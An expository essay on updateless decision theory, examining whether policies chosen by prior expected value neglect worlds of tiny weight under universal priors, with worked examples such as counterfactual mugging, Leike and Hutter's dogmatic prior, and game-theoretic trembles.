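# Updateless Policy Choice and the Neglect of Worlds with Tiny Prior Weight

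## Choosing a whole policy before seeing any evidence

An agent following updateless decision theory chooses one rule for how to act in every situation it could meet. It judges that rule by the probabilities it started with and keeps to it whatever it later observes. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, introduced the theory. In standard accounts of choice, the agent first revises its probabilities on the evidence and then takes whichever action now looks best.

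The two procedures usually lead to the same actions. They differ when something in the world, such as a skilled predictor, reacts to what the agent would have done in circumstances that never arose. They may also differ in improbable worlds. An agent that never revises its starting probabilities keeps the tiny ones too. If it finds itself in a world to which it gave less than one chance in a trillion, there is no obvious reason to expect a policy chosen with so little weight on that world to work well there.

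### Worlds, policies and ex ante value

A *world*, w, is one complete way that things might be. The agent's *prior*, P, gives each world a weight P(w), its probability before any evidence, and the weights add up to 1. A *policy*, π, is a rule that gives the agent's action for every observation it might make, including observations it never will make. Write U(w,π) for the utility of the way things go in w if the agent follows π. The *ex ante value* of the policy is its expected utility under the prior:

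V(π) = Σ P(w) U(w,π)

The sum runs over all worlds. An *updateless agent* follows the policy with the highest V, whatever it observes. An *updating agent* waits for an observation, removes the worlds that the observation rules out, rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1, and picks the action with the highest expected utility under the new weights.

U(w,π) depends on the whole policy, not just on the actions the agent takes in w. Suppose a bank can tell who would repay a loan and lends only to those people. The bank turns away a customer who would default, so her policy leaves her poorer even though she never gets a loan to default on.

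In Dai's own version, this dependence is literal because each world is a computer program that runs the agent, an algorithm S, somewhere inside it. S receives its memories and sense data as a string X and returns a string Y. It returns the same Y wherever a program runs it on X, including in a predictor's simulation of the agent. Dai defined utility over the whole list of world histories. This utility reduces to a weighted sum like V if the agent's preferences about one world do not depend on what happens in another. Using the formula requires knowing U(w,π), but a real agent would have to work out what follows from its choices. Dai left that to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and described handling such uncertainty as an open problem.

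This procedure never eliminates a world. When S receives X, it can ignore the programs that its answer to X does not affect, because they add the same amount to the total whichever answer it gives, but their weights do not change. Dai used an urn example to show that the procedure can still reproduce ordinary learning. The urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability of red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes up. The policy with the best average score is to state the share of red among the remaining balls, as an updating agent would, which is one half at first and four ninths if the first ball drawn is red.

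*What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), an exposition by the pseudonymous LessWrong contributor AlephNeil, gives a condition under which this agreement holds. If the player forgets nothing, and only the player's own moves and chance decide the outcome, then ordinary updating, working backwards from the end of the game, finds the best strategy. If utility is also a sum of amounts earned at each move, the player can treat each state of information as a separate problem. Disagreement requires something else in the game, usually a predictor.

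### Counterfactual mugging

The standard case of disagreement comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest being who predicts people's decisions correctly, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000 only if the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega explains the setup and asks for the money.

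There are two worlds, each with weight one half, and only two policies that matter. Taking dollars as utility:

| Policy | Tails | Heads | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An updateless agent pays because the policy of paying has an expected value of −$100 × ½ + $10,000 × ½ = $4,950. An updating agent that has seen tails ignores the heads world, so it compares losing $100 with losing nothing and refuses.

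Nesov ruled out the easy reasons for paying. The deal happens once, so the agent has no reputation to protect. It learns of the deal only after the toss, so it could not have bound itself by contract. In a postscript, Nesov also supposed that the coin lands the same way in nearly all branches of a many-worlds universe, so almost none of the agent's counterparts collect the $10,000. This rules out a defence of paying that relies on those counterparts. AlephNeil, for example, based updateless choice on the idea that every outcome of a random event really occurs, in parallel universes. Without that defence, the case for paying has to rest on value under the prior alone. Nesov ended by asking whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit is an example of winning.

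V's answer depends on what else the prior contains. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined No-mega, an equally trustworthy being who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If No-mega appears with probability p and Omega with probability 1 − p, the expected value of paying is $4,950(1 − p) and that of refusing is $10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. Another commenter objected that once Omega appears, the chance of dealing with Omega is close to 1. That is true for an updating agent, but an updateless agent keeps using the prior value of p after Omega appears. It pays because its prior gave No-mega little weight relative to Omega.

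### From single actions to whole policies

Dai's 2009 algorithm, now UDT 1.0, did not actually compare policies. It waited for an input and then looked for the best output to that one input, still judged by the prior. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, set out the formula. For an input X, the algorithm scores each possible output Y by

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X,Y,E) U(E)

Here E is a list of histories, one for each world-program, and M is the probability, according to the mathematical intuition, that those histories would occur if the algorithm answered X with Y.

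Dai had assumed that these separate choices would produce the best policy, but early in 2010 he found a case where they might not. Two copies of the agent sit in separate rooms, one with the input "1" and the other with the input "2", and each must answer A or B. If the answers differ, each copy receives $10; otherwise neither receives anything. The better answer for copy 1 depends on what the algorithm does with input 2, which copy 1 is not choosing. Because the copies are alike, they may well pick the same letter and get nothing. They would succeed if their mathematical intuition already predicted A from copy 1 and B from copy 2, but then the coordination would come from the intuition, and nothing in UDT 1.0 guarantees an intuition of that kind.

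UDT 1.1 removes the gap. The algorithm sets its input aside unread and scores every complete mapping f from inputs to outputs, which is to say every policy:

EU(f) = Σ M(f,E) U(E)

It then reads the input and returns the output that the best mapping assigns to it. The ex ante value V is the special case in which U(E) is a weighted sum over worlds and M leaves no uncertainty about how each world would run. In the two-room game, two of the four mappings earn nothing and the other two each earn $20 in total. If both copies break the tie between the best two in the same way, they implement the same mapping and give different answers.

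The fault in UDT 1.0 can appear even without ties. Suppose a coin toss decides what the agent sees, and the agent then chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing if it would have chosen differently after the other result. If it chooses separately for each observation and expects that it would take $10 after the other result, its best choice is to take $10 as well. An agent that compares whole policies will instead take $20 after either result, because that policy pays more. But comparing policies requires a much larger search. With two actions and 100 possible observations, there are 2^100 policies, more than 10^30, which is too many for any practical agent to score one by one.

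### The motive of dynamic consistency

An agent is *dynamically consistent* if, when the time comes to act, it prefers the action it would earlier have committed itself to. The updating agent in the mugging is not. If it had heard of the deal before Omega made any prediction, it would have valued the plan of paying at $4,950 and signed a contract fining it $1,000 for refusing. Without a contract, it refuses once it sees tails, because its information has changed even though its preferences have not. An updateless agent pays without a contract, because it follows the plan it would have committed to beforehand.

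*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argues for policy choice using a case of blackmail. A researcher can predict what a wealthy trading program will do by reading its source code. The researcher can also release a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the program wires the researcher $100 million within a day, but does so only if confident that the program will pay. A program that reasons from the facts in front of it pays, since $100 million is less than $150 million. The researcher therefore releases the virus against such a program, but not against one whose policy is to refuse.

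Their general argument is that updating on every observation and then choosing the best action is itself a policy, so the policy with the highest V cannot do worse than it and sometimes does better. This is correct, but "better" here means higher ex ante value, which an updating agent stops consulting once it has evidence. The blackmail case makes this measure look less questionable than it is, because with a perfect predictor the refusing program never suffers the consequences of refusing. In the mugging, an agent that has seen tails pays $100 and gets nothing back. Its policy accepts a loss in one world for a gain in another, and the prior determines how much weight each gets.

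Soares and Fallenstein showed that an updating agent can acquire the right policy only in part by rewriting itself. An agent that counts only the causal effects of its acts would make commitments to influence predictions that people make after the rewriting, but it sees no benefit in guarding against a blackmailer who copied its source code beforehand. Choosing a whole policy does not solve this problem unless the agent also treats its choice as settling the output of every copy of its algorithm, which is the other main idea in Dai's theory.

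### Worlds that hardly affect the sum

The choice of policy now depends on the prior. The problem arises with a *universal prior*, which spreads its weight over all computable hypotheses, meaning every world that some computer program could generate. A hypothesis whose shortest description takes K bits has a weight of about 2^-K, so worlds with long descriptions have very little weight.

Giving a possibility low weight is different from failing to conceive of it. A low-weight possibility has a positive prior probability, which enters every calculation of V, while a possibility that the agent has not conceived of has no prior probability at all. Pettigrew's *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* introduces the problem with the example of someone who sorts people into liberals, centrists and conservatives, and then acquires the concept of a leftist. This person has no earlier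 credence in "Jan is a leftist" to start from.

Let W be a world of weight 2^-40, or about 9 in 10 trillion, with utilities between 0 and 1. If nothing changes in any other world, the difference between the best and the worst possible outcome in W moves V by at most 2^-40. So if a world hardly affects V, what makes the chosen policy respond well there? One might reply that a tiny gain is still a gain, and that an agent seeking the highest V will take it. The reply assumes that the agent finds the exact maximum and that nothing in a more probable world hangs on its conduct in W. Judging whether neglect occurs, and whether it matters, therefore takes five checks:

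1. Estimate the weight that the prior gives to the world, from the length of its description.
2. Establish whether the exactly optimal policy neglects the world when no other world is involved.
3. Work out how much an approximate search leaves undecided, if it stops once V is close enough to the maximum.
4. Look for more probable worlds in which the outcome depends on what the agent would do in this one, since they may dictate its response.
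5. Decide whether any neglect that remains is a fault, or only what the agent's prior and utilities call for.

A repair is needed only if the last check finds a fault. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose that the agent rebuild its prior whenever it conceives of new possibilities, but it is unclear what that can add to a prior that already covers every computable world. Other proposals leave the prior's contents unchanged and have the agent reconsider its policy later, through delayed updating or bargaining among the hypotheses.

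## Estimating how much weight a universal prior gives a world

Estimating a world's weight starts from the length of its description. Fix a *universal Turing machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program, and write programs for it in zeros and ones. The *description length* K of a world is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, give a hypothesis with description length K the weight

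P = 2^-K / Z

where Z is the sum of 2^-K over all hypotheses, so that the weights add up to 1. The factor 2^-K is the chance of producing a particular K-bit program by tossing a fair coin for each bit, and every extra bit halves it. Z is finite because each program shows where it ends, so that no program is the beginning of another. Kraft's inequality, a standard result about such codes, then keeps Z at or below 1. Dividing by Z can therefore raise a weight but never lower it.

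Showing that a world has a lot of weight is easier than showing that it has little. Any known program for a world puts an upper limit on K, and so a lower limit on the weight. No general procedure finds the shortest program, so a world that looks complicated may have more weight than anyone has noticed. The digits of π look random, for example, but a short program prints them. Counting can still show that short descriptions are rare. There are fewer than 2^40 programs shorter than 40 bits, so out of 2^60 different worlds, fewer than one in a million can have a description that short.

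### Long descriptions and world W

At most 2^n hypotheses have descriptions of n bits or fewer, since each adds at least 2^-n to a sum that cannot exceed 1. As n grows, the total weight of these hypotheses climbs towards 1, because all the weights together add up to 1. What is left for the longer ones must shrink towards nothing:

Σ P(w) over all w with K(w) > n → 0 as n → ∞

This total shrinks more slowly than the weight of a single world, because there are many worlds of each length. If 2^30 worlds have 40-bit descriptions, their combined weight is at least 2^-10, or about one in a thousand. Any other prior over infinitely many worlds also gives tiny weights to all but finitely many of them, since at most 2^40 worlds can have a weight of 2^-40 or more. The universal prior only determines which worlds get the tiny weights.

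For world W, with its weight of 2^-40 and utilities between 0 and 1, the term in V is tiny whatever the policy:

0 ≤ P(W) U(W,π) ≤ 2^-40 × 1 ≈ 9.1 × 10^-13

In a world of weight 2^-20, a gain of one millionth of the utility scale adds slightly more to V than replacing the worst outcome in W with the best.

Forty bits is a very short description, about as long as five characters of plain text. A world that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of about 10^-301, so most worlds have far less weight than W.

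### Worlds, histories and kinds of situation

A hypothesis that leaves some events to chance covers many worlds and divides its weight among them. For example, Li and Teng's class of hypotheses includes one in which a fair coin produces the data, which gives every sequence of t flips probability 2^-t. The weight of an *observation history* (everything the agent has seen so far) is the sum, over all hypotheses, of the hypothesis's weight multiplied by the probability it gives that history.

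Anyone can reach a history of tiny weight in a few minutes by flipping a coin forty times. The fair-coin hypothesis gives each of the 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) possible records a probability of 2^-40. Other hypotheses cannot add much weight to most of these records, because the weights of all the records add up to at most 1, so their average is at most 2^-40. A few records get extra weight, such as forty heads in a row, which the short program that prints heads forever also produces. But nearly every observer ends up with a history about as improbable as W, or more so. Tiny weight is normal for an observer with a long memory, so it is not in itself a sign of trouble.

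Suppose this observer is now offered a bet on the next flip at better than even odds. If the coin is fair, she should accept no matter how the first forty flips landed. Her kind of situation, having seen forty flips and been offered this bet, includes every possible record, so under the fair-coin hypothesis it has the full weight of that hypothesis. If accepting is worth 0.1 in utility, a policy that always declines loses 0.1 times the weight of the hypothesis, while a policy that declines only after one particular record loses 2^-40 of that amount. The rule for this bet therefore matters a great deal to V, even though none of the roughly one trillion histories it covers does on its own.

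W's weight therefore means little until one knows what its forty bits describe. If they record how forty coins fell in an otherwise ordinary world, where nothing depends on the result, the response that suits W also suits about a trillion similar worlds, and a policy that gets it wrong in all of them loses a lot in V. If they instead describe a peculiar law that makes the usual action harmful in W alone, no other world shares the right response, and only W's tiny weight favours that response.

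Lang points out in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* that a hypothesis about one's own observations must describe both the universe and one's place in it. An observer in a universe with simple laws may therefore need a long description if it takes forty bits to pick her out from everyone else. These extra bits do not reduce the weights in V, because P(w) is the weight of the whole world and the policy acts wherever its input occurs in that world.

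However, the small factor can reappear in the utilities. A short program can list all 2^40 coin records, so a world with one observer for each record is much easier to describe than a world with only one particular record. If the larger world's utility is the average over its observers, and each observer's actions affect only herself, then changing what the policy does after one record changes that utility by at most 2^-40.

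### Why the utilities need a limit

A world's importance in V is its weight times the utility at stake there, so a large enough utility can make up for even a tiny weight. If the best outcome in W were worth 2^50 instead of 1, W could add 2^10, or 1,024, to V.

De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, proved that unbounded utilities prevent expected utility from converging under universal priors generally. In his model, an agent and an environment take turns, and utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of the agent's perceptions. The prior gives every computable environment a positive probability, with a positive lower bound that a program can compute from the environment's description. If utility has no upper limit, and a program can recognise perceptions that guarantee more than any given amount of it, then the expected utility of every policy is either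 infinite or undefined. If utility also has no lower limit, and a program can recognise perceptions that guarantee less than any given amount, then expected utility is always undefined.

The proof uses the fact that short programs can produce enormous numbers. For any computable function of n, the largest number that any of the first n programs can output exceeds the function's value for infinitely many n. De Blanc used these numbers to construct a sequence of environments, each of which gives the agent at least the corresponding utility whatever it does. The lower bounds on the environments' probabilities shrink only at a computable rate. Utility times probability is therefore at least 1 for infinitely many environments in the sequence, and a sum with infinitely many such terms cannot converge. The argument works both before the first observation and after any finite number of them, so it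 applies to ex ante value, and updating does not avoid it.

The assumption that utility depends only on perceptions is questionable, as de Blanc acknowledged. The agent in Dai's theory cares about the histories of worlds, so whether its expected utility is finite depends on its particular utility function. One could also use an uncomputable utility function or consider fewer environments, but the simplest remedy is to bound the utilities, which guarantees that the sum converges. Bounding is the only remedy for computable utility functions of the kind treated in an earlier paper, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), because their expected utilities converge if and only if the functions are bounded.

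W can matter even when the utility function is bounded. If the best outcome in W is a trillion times better than anything at stake in ordinary worlds, the ordinary stakes are only 10^-12 on a scale from 0 to 1. W, with a weight of 9.1 × 10^-13 and a stake of 1, then adds about as much to V as the ordinary worlds do, even if they have nearly all the weight. Judging whether W is negligible therefore requires estimating the stakes in more probable worlds as well as W's weight.

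### The choice of universal machine

All these weights depend on which universal machine runs the programs. One machine can run another's programs if a translator is placed before them. If a translator of at most c bits is enough in each direction, switching machines changes description lengths by at most c bits. This result is called the *invariance theorem*. It requires machines that can simulate others by adding a fixed number of bits, and some universal machines cannot. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of a machine that reads its input as a string of ones, so even a program of modest length needs an enormously long input.

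Li and Teng derive that changing the machine multiplies or divides a weight by at most 4^c, with one factor of 2^c from the description lengths and another from the difference in Z. This bound holds for weights based on the shortest program. Lang shows that there may be no such constant bound if the weights are instead based on the chance that random code encodes a hypothesis.

The choice of machine matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know the weight of W. With a translator of 20 bits, which is less than three characters of text, the limit of 4^c is 2^40, so W's weight could be anything from 2^-80 to nearly 1. People usually treat the choice as unimportant because, as *Realism about the external world* (2026) explains, the theorems of algorithmic information theory hold for every universal machine and give probabilities only up to a constant factor.

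Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains that once two machines are fixed, the constant limits the difference in description length for every sequence, but if the sequence is fixed first and the machines are chosen afterwards, the difference can be arbitrarily large. A lemma in Leike and Hutter (2015), *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, gives an easy way to produce such a difference. Halving all the weights in a universal prior and giving the freed half to any computable hypothesis yields another universal prior. So if W is computable, some universal prior gives it a weight of at least one half.

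There is also no obvious way to choose the right machine. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved that feeding random bits to universal machines yields the same class of priors over data as averaging all the hypotheses with positive weights, given a mild condition on how one computes the weights. Choosing a machine therefore leaves about as much freedom as choosing the weights directly. Averaging over all the machines does not help either, since *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that this leads back to the same class. Leike and Hutter describe how Markus Müller tried in 2010 to weight machines by how briefly they can simulate one another. He looked for weights that this process would leave unchanged, but none exist.

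For a predictor that updates, the choice of machine matters less as data come in. Suppose hypothesis A predicts every bit correctly and with certainty, while hypothesis B treats each bit as a coin flip. Each observed bit then doubles the odds of A against B. If one machine gives A odds 2^20 times lower than another machine does, 20 more bits make up the difference. More generally, as Sterkenburg explains, an ideal updating predictor's probabilities converge to the true ones, with probability 1, as long as the true hypothesis started with positive weight. The total prediction error along the way is also bounded.

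An updateless agent never makes this correction to its weights. This doesn't affect its actions in simple problems like Dai's urn, but it does in the mugging with No-mega. Paying was better there only if No-mega's prior probability p was below about 0.33, so an agent with p = 0.2 pays. On a machine where No-mega's description is two bits shorter and Omega's is the same length as before, the odds of No-mega against Omega rise from 1:4 to 1:1, so p becomes 0.5 and the agent permanently refuses to pay.

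### Two universal priors that mislead an updating agent

Updating does not solve the problem for every agent. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, starts with a universal prior over computable environments, updates on everything it observes, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and later rewards count for less. Leike and Hutter constructed two universal priors under which AIXI behaves badly despite updating.

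Their *indifference prior* is for an agent that cares only about its first m steps. In the simplest case, the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. The new machine reads the first m bits of each program as a mask, with one bit per step. If a step's bit is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it to the environment. All masks have equal weight, so the environment is equally likely to receive either action, whichever the agent picks. The agent's actions do not change the probabilities of what it sees during those m steps, so every policy has the same expected reward and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Updating does not help, because the agent learns nothing about the rest of the mask from earlier steps. The construction is artificial, as Leike and Hutter say. The machine has no programs of m bits or fewer, and the result no longer holds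 if the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same.

The *dogmatic prior* is more troubling. Pick any computable policy π, however poor, and a small number ε. Let ξ be an ordinary universal mixture, meaning the average of all the environments under a universal prior. Construct an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward for ever after the first departure from π. The new prior corresponds to the mixture

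ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

ν and ξ predict the same observations as long as the agent follows π, so updating leaves their weights at 1/(1+ε) for ν and ε/(1+ε) for ξ. Departing from π yields no reward in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its expected value is at most ε/(1+ε), which is less than ε. π's action is therefore the only optimal one whenever the expected reward under ξ from continuing with π is above ε, as Leike and Hutter proved.

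With ε = 0.01, the agent stays about 99% sure that it is in ν. It will keep to a policy with an expected reward of 0.02 even if some alternative would earn close to 1 in ξ. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If π gets only every third bit right, AIXI with this prior does too, so random guessing beats it. AIXI sees only what happens when it follows π. A pure predictor doesn't have this problem, because it sees the next bit whatever it predicted, and no prediction can lead to punishment later.

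One might try to rule out such priors by allowing only machines that can be translated to and from a familiar machine in a few bits. This works against the indifference prior, because its machine needs about m bits to run the original machine. It works less well against the dogmatic prior, because both translations can be short. With ε = 0.01, running the original machine on the dogmatic one takes at most 7 bits. Running the dogmatic machine on the original one requires describing π and ε, and the description of π is short if π is something like "do nothing". Leike and Hutter add that the requirement only moves the problem to choosing the familiar machine.

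Nothing in these environments predicts the agent, so an updateless agent with the dogmatic prior would also follow π. The prior causes the bad behaviour in both kinds of agent. For AIXI, added exploration can help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and Hutter warn that some exploration methods require actions the agent expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Exploration helps an updateless agent less, because any policy that explores early has very low expected value under the dogmatic prior, so the agent would not choose one.

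## Checking whether the exactly optimal policy neglects improbable worlds

An exactly optimal policy does not neglect a world merely because the world is improbable. If the agent's response to what it sees in that world has no effect in other worlds, the low weight scales down the value of every response by the same factor, so the best response doesn't change. In that case, an updateless agent does what an updating agent with the same prior would do.

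Suppose an agent sees the winning lottery numbers and can then buy one particular ticket for $1. The ticket has a one in ten million prior chance of matching, and it pays $1 million if it does. Taking dollars as utility, the ex ante value of never buying is $0, that of always buying is about −$0.90, and that of buying only if the ticket matches is 10^-7 × $999,999, or about $0.10. An updateless agent therefore buys the ticket when it sees that the numbers match, even though it never revises the one in ten million.

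### Why the weight cancels

Let o be an observation and P(o) the total weight of the worlds in which the agent sees o. Hold the rest of the policy fixed and vary only the response to o, written a. Suppose this response changes nothing in worlds where the agent does not see o. Then

V(π) = C + Σ P(w) U(w,a)

where the sum runs over the worlds in which the agent sees o, and C is the contribution of all the others. An updating agent that sees o gives each world in the sum the weight P(w|o) = P(w)/P(o). Replacing P(w) with P(o) P(w|o) gives

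V(π) = C + P(o) × Σ P(w|o) U(w,a)

The new sum is the expected utility of a conditional on o, which is the quantity an updating agent maximises. C and P(o) are the same for every a, so if P(o) is positive, the response with the highest V is also the best by the updating agent's standard.

Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, prove a version of this without using probabilities. They divide the possible states of the world into cells, which one can think of as the agent's possible observations, and a strategy picks an available act for each cell. Suppose the best strategy picked act x in some cell, although act z was better given that cell. Replacing x with z only in that cell would then produce a better strategy, which is a contradiction. The proof applies to any cell, however unlikely, and assumes that preferences are complete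 and transitive, and that they do not change when one mixes both options with the same third option in the same proportion.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis on agents that learn in unknown environments, states the corresponding result for agents that act many times. A policy with the highest possible value at the start takes optimal actions after every history it can reach.

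### The better action in W

Suppose the agent sees o only in W, where action A is worth 0.9 and action B is worth 0.2. Before any observation, the difference between responding with A and responding with B is

2^-40 × (0.9 − 0.2) ≈ 6.4 × 10^-13

The difference between A and B is 0.7 after the observation and 6.4 × 10^-13 ex ante. An exact maximiser chooses A, because the ex ante difference is positive and no other term in V favours B. If W's description took 1,000 bits instead of 40, the ex ante difference would be about 6.5 × 10^-302, and the agent would still choose A.

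But the agent responds to observations, and other worlds may look the same as W. Let R be a world of weight 2^-30 in which the agent also sees o, but where A is worth 0.2 and B is worth 0.9. R has 1,024 times the weight of W.

| Response to o | Share of V, in units of 2^-40 | Expected utility given o |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 + 0.2 × 1,024 = 205.7 | 0.201 |
| B | 0.2 + 0.9 × 1,024 = 921.8 | 0.899 |

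Both kinds of agent now choose B, which is the wrong action in W. An updating agent that sees o still thinks R is about a thousand times more likely than W, so the choice of B isn't caused by refusing to update. If a later observation rules out R, both agents then do whatever suits W.

Worlds like R always exist under a universal prior. Leike and Hutter use them to prove that no policy does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. Given two policies that diverge after some history, they construct an environment that reproduces this history and then gives the first policy a reward of 1 forever and the second a reward of 0. So for any world where A is the right response to o, there is another with the same observations where B is right. The response depends on the weights of these worlds relative to each other, not on W's tiny absolute weight.

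This partly answers an objection in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, a post on the foundations of updateless decision theory. According to the post, reasonable priors should eventually agree as evidence comes in, but updatelessness removes this safeguard, so an agent with sufficiently mistaken beliefs may never find out that it was wrong. But where the weight cancels, updateless agents with different priors act as updating agents with those priors would, so if the updating agents come to behave alike, the updateless agents do too. The objection still applies in cases such as the mugging with No-mega, where what the agent does after one observation affects how it fares after another.

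### What the result assumes

The argument rests on four assumptions.

The first is that o has positive weight. Without it, V does not constrain the response at all.

The second is separability, meaning that the response to o affects the payoff only in worlds where the agent sees o. Counterfactual mugging violates separability because paying after tails changes the payoff after heads. The heads world is then no longer part of the constant C, so the two kinds of agent can disagree.

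Third, the agent must find the exact maximum. A search that stops within 10^-12 of the highest V could return either action in W. A maximum must also exist. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that one exists for agents that have finitely many actions and possible observations at each step, bounded rewards, and a discount that keeps the total weight on future rewards finite. With infinitely many actions, there may be no maximum. For example, if an agent can answer o with any positive whole number n and receives 1 − 1/n, every answer is worse than the next one up. An updating agent has the same problem.

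The last assumption is that one response is strictly best. If two responses have equal expected utility given o, they also give equal V, and the agent may take either. An updateless agent and an updating agent could then act differently, but neither would lose expected utility under its own prior. Low prior weight does not create such ties, because even a gap of 6.4 × 10^-13 makes one response strictly better. Ties are a bigger problem when several responses have to be coordinated, as in Dai's two-room game.

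### Observations with zero probability

If P(o) is exactly zero, the response to o contributes 0 × 0.9 = 0 to V if it is A and 0 × 0.2 = 0 if it is B. Every response is then optimal, including terrible ones. Updating doesn't help, because P(w)/P(o) is 0/0, which is undefined. Blume and colleagues' proof still holds in this case, but only trivially, because standard expected utility theory treats all acts as equally good given an event of probability zero. An exact maximiser therefore has to choose A even at a weight of 2^-1000, but can choose any response at zero.

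Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s, because a strategy has to specify what a player would do in parts of a game that nobody expects to reach. Suppose a shop earns 2 and its rival earns 0 if the rival stays out of the shop's market. If the rival enters, the shop can share the market, which gives each of them 1, or start a price war, which gives the shop 0 and the rival −1. In one equilibrium, the shop plans a price war and the rival stays out, since neither can gain by changing its own strategy alone. The plan doesn't lower the shop's payoff because the rival never enters, but if the rival did enter, the shop would do better to share.

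One remedy is to suppose that players make small mistakes, or *trembles*. Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, revised his earlier definition of a perfect equilibrium to deal with the parts of a game that play does not reach. In the revised definition, every action has at least a small probability, and a perfect equilibrium is a limit of equilibria as these minimum probabilities shrink to zero. If the rival enters by mistake with probability t, planning a price war lowers the shop's expected payoff by t × (1 − 0) = t, so sharing is better for every t above zero. This is the same calculation as for W, with t in place of 2^-40. Fabbri and Moroni (2024), in *Dynamic Games with Noisy Informational Asymmetries*, extend the method to games with infinitely many periods. They prove that as long as players take every action with positive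 probability, equilibrium play is optimal given what each player believes after its own private history.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, instead made beliefs part of the solution. A *sequential equilibrium* specifies what each player would believe at every point where it might have to move, even points that play never reaches, and requires every decision to be part of an optimal strategy for the rest of the game, given those beliefs. As Kreps and Ramey (1987) explain in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, the beliefs come from Bayes' rule at points that play reaches in equilibrium. Elsewhere, they are limits of the beliefs that Bayes' rule would give if players made small random mistakes, as the probability of those mistakes goes to zero. Suppose a player is at a point that could be reached through one mistake, with probability t, or through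 two, with probability t². The player's belief that there was only one mistake is t/(t + t²), which approaches 1 as t shrinks. If two routes each need one mistake, the belief depends on the relative probabilities of those mistakes, which the equilibrium strategies alone do not determine.

### Lexicographic probabilities

Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel let events be infinitely unlikely without being impossible. Their agent has an ordered list of probability distributions, called a *lexicographic probability system*. The agent compares options by expected utility under the first distribution, uses the second only to break ties, and so on, much as a dictionary orders words by first letter, then by second.

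Their example is a die that might land on an edge or a corner. The first distribution gives each of the six faces a probability of 1/6, the second gives each of the twelve edges 1/12, and the third gives each of the eight corners 1/8. One bet pays $v if the die lands on face 1. Another pays $1 if it lands on face 2 or on any edge. When v is exactly 1, the bets tie under the first distribution, and the edges make the second bet better. If v is even slightly above 1, the first bet is better and the edges do not matter.

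If the die lands on an edge, the agent discards the first distribution, which gave that event zero probability, and uses the second, so it still has definite preferences. Blume and colleagues show that one can also write these beliefs as a single distribution that includes infinitesimals, positive numbers smaller than every ordinary positive number. One can divide by an infinitesimal, so the usual formula for conditional probability works again and P(o) cancels as before.

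A companion paper, Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel's *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements* (1991), connects this approach to trembles. For any finite set of options, mixing the distributions on the list, with ever smaller shares for the later ones, gives the same strict preferences. Conversely, any sequence of trembles over finitely many states contains a subsequence that corresponds to such a list. The paper also contrasts lexicographic agents, who always use their secondary beliefs to break ties, with players in a sequential equilibrium, who consult theirs only after something has contradicted their primary beliefs. If every state has positive probability in some distribution on the list, a lexicographic agent never picks an option that is worse than another in some states and better in none, whereas a player in a sequential equilibrium might.

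### Why a universal prior does not need these remedies

Under a universal prior, no finite sequence of observations has zero probability. Let M(x) be the chance that a universal machine's output begins with the sequence x when random coin flips supply its program. *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* (2015) gives the bound

M(x) ≥ 2^-Km(x)

where Km(x) is the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x. Some program always does this, if only by containing a copy of x, so the bound is above zero. *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* gives a theorem that provides another bound. Up to a constant factor, M(x) is at least 2^-K(ρ) times the probability of x under any computable hypothesis ρ. If ρ is a fair coin, every record of n flips gets at least a fixed positive multiple of 2^-n. The agent's actions cannot bring the probability down to zero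 either, because one computable environment produces exactly the observations in x whatever the agent does, and a universal prior gives every computable environment some weight.

This holds even in worlds the prior leaves out. No program can compute the probabilities for a coin with an uncomputable bias, so the prior gives that coin no weight. Yet every finite record of its flips has positive weight, and the prior includes coins with rational biases arbitrarily close to the true one. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains, a predictor that updates a universal prior still succeeds on such a coin. An exact updateless agent betting on the flips would place the same bets as an updating one, provided its bets affect nothing else.

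A history can still have zero probability if the policy itself rules it out. If a policy always takes A at some point, then a history in which the agent took B there has zero probability under that policy, and V does not constrain the policy's choices after that history. In the usual model of an agent and its environment, this matters only if the agent can fail to carry out its own policy, and trembles are a sensible way to allow for that. This problem does not arise in Dai's version, where memories are part of the input string. For any given string, including one with a false memory of choosing B, some program runs the agent's algorithm on it, so that input has positive weight.

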